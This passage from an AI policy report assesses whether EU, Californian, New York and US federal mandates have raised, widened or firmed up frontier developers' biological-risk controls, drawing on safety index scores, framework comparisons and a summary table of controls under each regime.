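| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 | No |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | -0.58 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 | No |

The three companies that did not sign the code improved by about 0.21 on average, while the average for the four signatories fell slightly. If the code had quickly raised standards generally, one would expect the signatories to have improved more. But the comparison is crude because it covers only seven companies, and the signatories' average fell only because xAI's score did. The index also covers matters unrelated to biology, such as military contracts and sexual images of real people, and the Institute added indicators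 and at least one new panel member between the two editions. Meta must still obey the AI Act even though it did not sign the code.

The grades for risk assessment bear more directly on biological access controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed. Reviewers thought Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. The code doesn't require such trials.

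The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the code. The index is therefore an early measurement, made when the European duties applied but carried no penalty.

Stelling and colleagues provide a more detailed baseline by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only what companies had promised, not what they did, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 51%, so a law could raise the written standard considerably just by requiring what at least one developer already promises.

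The twelve companies scored poorly on the criteria closest to biological safeguards. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described any outside check on their protections against misuse, and both left it optional. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues used criteria similar to parts of the EU code but left scoring against the code itself to future work. The closest thing to a compliance study is the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose reviewers judged companies' practices to be below the code's standard. They cited a lack of independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. That was four months after the duties took effect, and reviewers for the summer edition still found most of the same gaps.

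### Other explanations for the changes

Even a clear improvement after August 2025 would not prove that the mandates caused it, because other things changed around the same time. Models became more capable, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of its test results, and OpenAI began treating models as High risk that July. Both companies would probably have tightened their controls in 2025 without any law.

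Competition had the opposite effect. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for its 2026 rewrite: its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could implement some of the safeguards it had planned. It uses biology to illustrate the first reason. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it finished.

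Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year, so he began in early 2025, before the EU had finished its code or California had passed its law. The mandates are therefore very unlikely to have started that retreat, but they did not stop it.

The timing of changes in biological filters during 2026 is also weak evidence that mandates caused them. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began to refuse many more of the dangerous requests in SecureBio's BioTIER test, while refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell. All three developers faced the same deadline, as European enforcement was due to begin on 2 August.

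Incidents and direct pressure also influence developers' practice. Anthropic trained its new hacking filter for Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks because the Commerce Department had restricted the model, not because of any standing rule.

A simple comparison might also understate the mandates' effect. The AI Act became law in 2024, and developers helped draft the code. Some may have improved their tests before they had to, which would make part of the law's effect look like voluntary practice.

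### Whether the mandates only codify

Sceptics argue that the mandates made existing practices compulsory without raising standards. They base this on the claims that the duties copy frameworks companies had already written, that companies still choose their own thresholds, and that no regulator has to approve a release.

American state laws have largely copied what developers were already doing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most ambitious had failed, while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

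Much of the EU's code of practice resembles what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched industry practices to the code's safety measures. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code as a whole went "far beyond current industry practices". The low scores for outside checks support that judgement. In their frameworks in 2025, developers promised almost no independent testing of safeguards, and none promised evaluators the freedom to publish. Under the code, outside evaluation is the norm, and officials receive a report with sample outputs that no company had routinely handed over.

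Some companies did more than their frameworks required. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio early access to GPT-5.5 though its framework did not firmly require this. The European duty therefore added less at OpenAI than the documents alone suggest, and more at companies that had never given outsiders access.

Companies choose their own thresholds under every mandate now in force. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how much this leaves open, though METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, so it is not evidence of what any real company does. The August version was organised around the four risks in the EU code. The November version added California's SB 53 and a key showing which passages came from the code, which from SB 53, and which from neither. One new heading was for the reports that SB 53 requires on the risks of internal use. The biological threshold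 came from neither the code nor SB 53. In the August version, METR tells developers that its tiers and safeguards "are not prescribed by the Code of Practice" and that they may adopt others.

CSET argues that requiring companies to define thresholds beforehand offers some protection, because a company then can't quietly decide after a bad test result that the risk is acceptable. The requirement does help, but CSET overstates the benefit when it says that companies cannot adjust their tolerance before a release. A signatory can still revise its framework if it logs the change and gives reasons. The AI Office would be able to see a convenient change, but an official would then have to be willing to object.

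No regulator approves releases, but mandates may still influence developers, just as the prospect of a tax audit affects a company's accounts even though tax authorities do not approve them before publication. The Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the market after release. These powers work better for closed models than for open-weight ones, whose copies nobody can recall, and they do not help people already harmed by a pathogen. For biology, the lack of prior approval is therefore a serious gap mainly where the first mistake cannot be undone.

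The sceptics are mostly right about California and New York and partly wrong about Europe. They also assume that codifying a practice is worth little, but that depends on whether companies would have kept it up without a law. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. A legal duty that only preserved last year's promises would have been an improvement, but none of the mandates preserved the promise to pause.

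### What the case for strengthening can show

Supporters of the mandates mainly argue that companies that did little must now publish, that companies that break their promises can be punished, and that careful developers no longer bear the cost of safeguards alone.

There is little sign so far that the mandates have led more companies to publish frameworks. Five of the nine companies in the index had published one by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five had done so by March 2025, at least in draft. The other four, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published one. Three of those are Chinese, and the American laws may not cover any of the four. The duty to publish has therefore applied mostly to companies that were publishing anyway, although it would prevent them from stopping.

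On paper, the larger change is that developers can now be penalized. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one study found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and did worst on securing model weights. Under SB 53, California could seek a penalty if xAI released a covered model without a report today. The law also requires a large developer that materially changes the framework the law requires to publish its reasons within 30 days. This would have covered the kind of change Google DeepMind made in 2025, when it replaced its biological threshold without giving reasons.

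Publishing frameworks matters because outsiders use them. The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on a published framework, and Stelling and colleagues found the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI by comparing old and new versions. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53's approach "evidence-generating transparency", while Americans for Responsible Innovation dismisses it as "mere transparency". The evidence is useful if someone acts on it, but no authority has yet penalised a developer over a commitment on biological risk.

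Keeping two documents also reduces a company's risk of punishment. It can put its more ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and the ones it is surer of meeting in the legal framework. If it broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, California would probably have to prove that the promise was false or misleading, which is harder than proving that the company broke it. Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, now includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company says it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

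The law may have made some voluntary disclosure easier. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly what California and the EU already expect the company to send to officials. Once a company has to prepare that material, publishing a version of it takes little extra work.

The argument about shared costs is the most persuasive in principle. Suppose a strict biology filter costs a developer 2% of its revenue in computing and another 5% in customers who leave for a rival without one. If every developer has to run the filter, most of those customers have no better alternative except open-weight models, and the cost falls towards 2%. Anthropic gives a similar reason for now promising to protect its weights against states only if other developers do too. Williams and Freund reply that a company which believes this should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since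 called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models.

A law spreads the burden of a safeguard among developers only if it requires that safeguard from all of them. None of the current mandates requires protection against state-level theft, and none limits how often a biological filter may fail, so a developer with a stricter filter than its rivals still bears that burden alone. The code comes closest to spreading the burden through its requirements for outside evaluation and a minimum standard of weight security, which all signatories with comparable models have to meet.

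### The controls under each mandate

The following table applies the report's four questions to each control. "Higher" means a mandate requires more than the leading developers were already doing. "Wider" means it binds companies that had done little. "Firmer" means it makes the control harder to weaken. "Checked" means officials get evidence they can use to judge whether the control works.

| Control | Voluntary practice | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 | Federal policy |
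|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological tests | Extensive at the leaders, sparse elsewhere | Higher, wider, firmer, checked | Wider, firmer | Wider, firmer | Checked, if the company agrees |
| Capability thresholds | Each company sets its own | Wider, firmer, checked | Wider, firmer | Wider, firmer | None for biology |
| Refusals and filters | Strong on some models, weak on others | Wider, firmer, checked | Firmer, if promised | Firmer, if promised | Voluntary Accord only |
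| Verified access | Programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI | Optional | Firmer, if promised | Firmer, if promised | None |
| Security of weights | Varies by company | Wider, firmer, checked | Firmer, if promised | Firmer, if promised | None in general |
| Outside evaluation | Common at the leaders, on their terms | Higher, wider, firmer, checked, with exemptions | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Voluntary Accord and agreements |
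| Reports on each model | Public system cards | Higher, wider, firmer, checked | Wider, firmer | Wider, firmer | None |
| Incident reports | Occasional | Higher, wider, firmer, mostly after harm | Higher, wider, firmer, mostly after harm | Higher, wider, firmer, mostly after harm | Anthropic's promise to agencies |

The entries describe the rules as written. For example, "wider" in the European column assumes that the Commission could make a company such as DeepSeek comply. No mandate is rated "higher" for refusals, filters or verified access, the controls that determine whether a particular person gets dangerous help. The laws raise requirements for developers mainly in testing and reporting.

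### Whether enforceable promises become vague ones

In the state columns, "firmer" depends on how precise the company's promise was. A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, because precise promises are easier to break. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval set by its own policy. It described the risk as minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. A large developer with a similar lapse under SB 53 could face a penalty, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise "regular" evaluations instead of a fixed interval.

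xAI's move from "would" to "may" is what this incentive predicts, and so is Google DeepMind's less specific biological threshold. Both companies made these changes before California could penalise anyone, however, and Google DeepMind's other revisions suggest that it was also thinking about competitors. Companies may have been preparing for enforcement, but nothing they have published confirms it.

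Supporters of the laws can reply that a company cannot omit required subjects from its framework. The law firm Freshfields lists the subjects that SB 53 requires. New York will require more detail on each, and the EU sets some standards of its own.

Minimum content requirements of this kind make companies address a topic but do less to stop them from being vague. A company has to write something about outside assessors, but in California it can write that it may consult them where appropriate. The laws may have made companies' frameworks longer without making them much more precise. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

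Developers could word their commitments more precisely. METR's example covers a model that could guide non-experts towards a weapon able to kill more than 100 people. It would require identity checks before anyone could use the model's advanced chemical and biological abilities, and it would bar the developer from releasing the weights openly. Testers would also have to spend thousands of hours looking for a single technique that defeats all the safeguards, without finding one. An outsider could check each of these promises. A legislature that wanted to reduce the incentive to be vague could require every framework to state who gets access, how long testers must attack the filters, and what result would stop a release.
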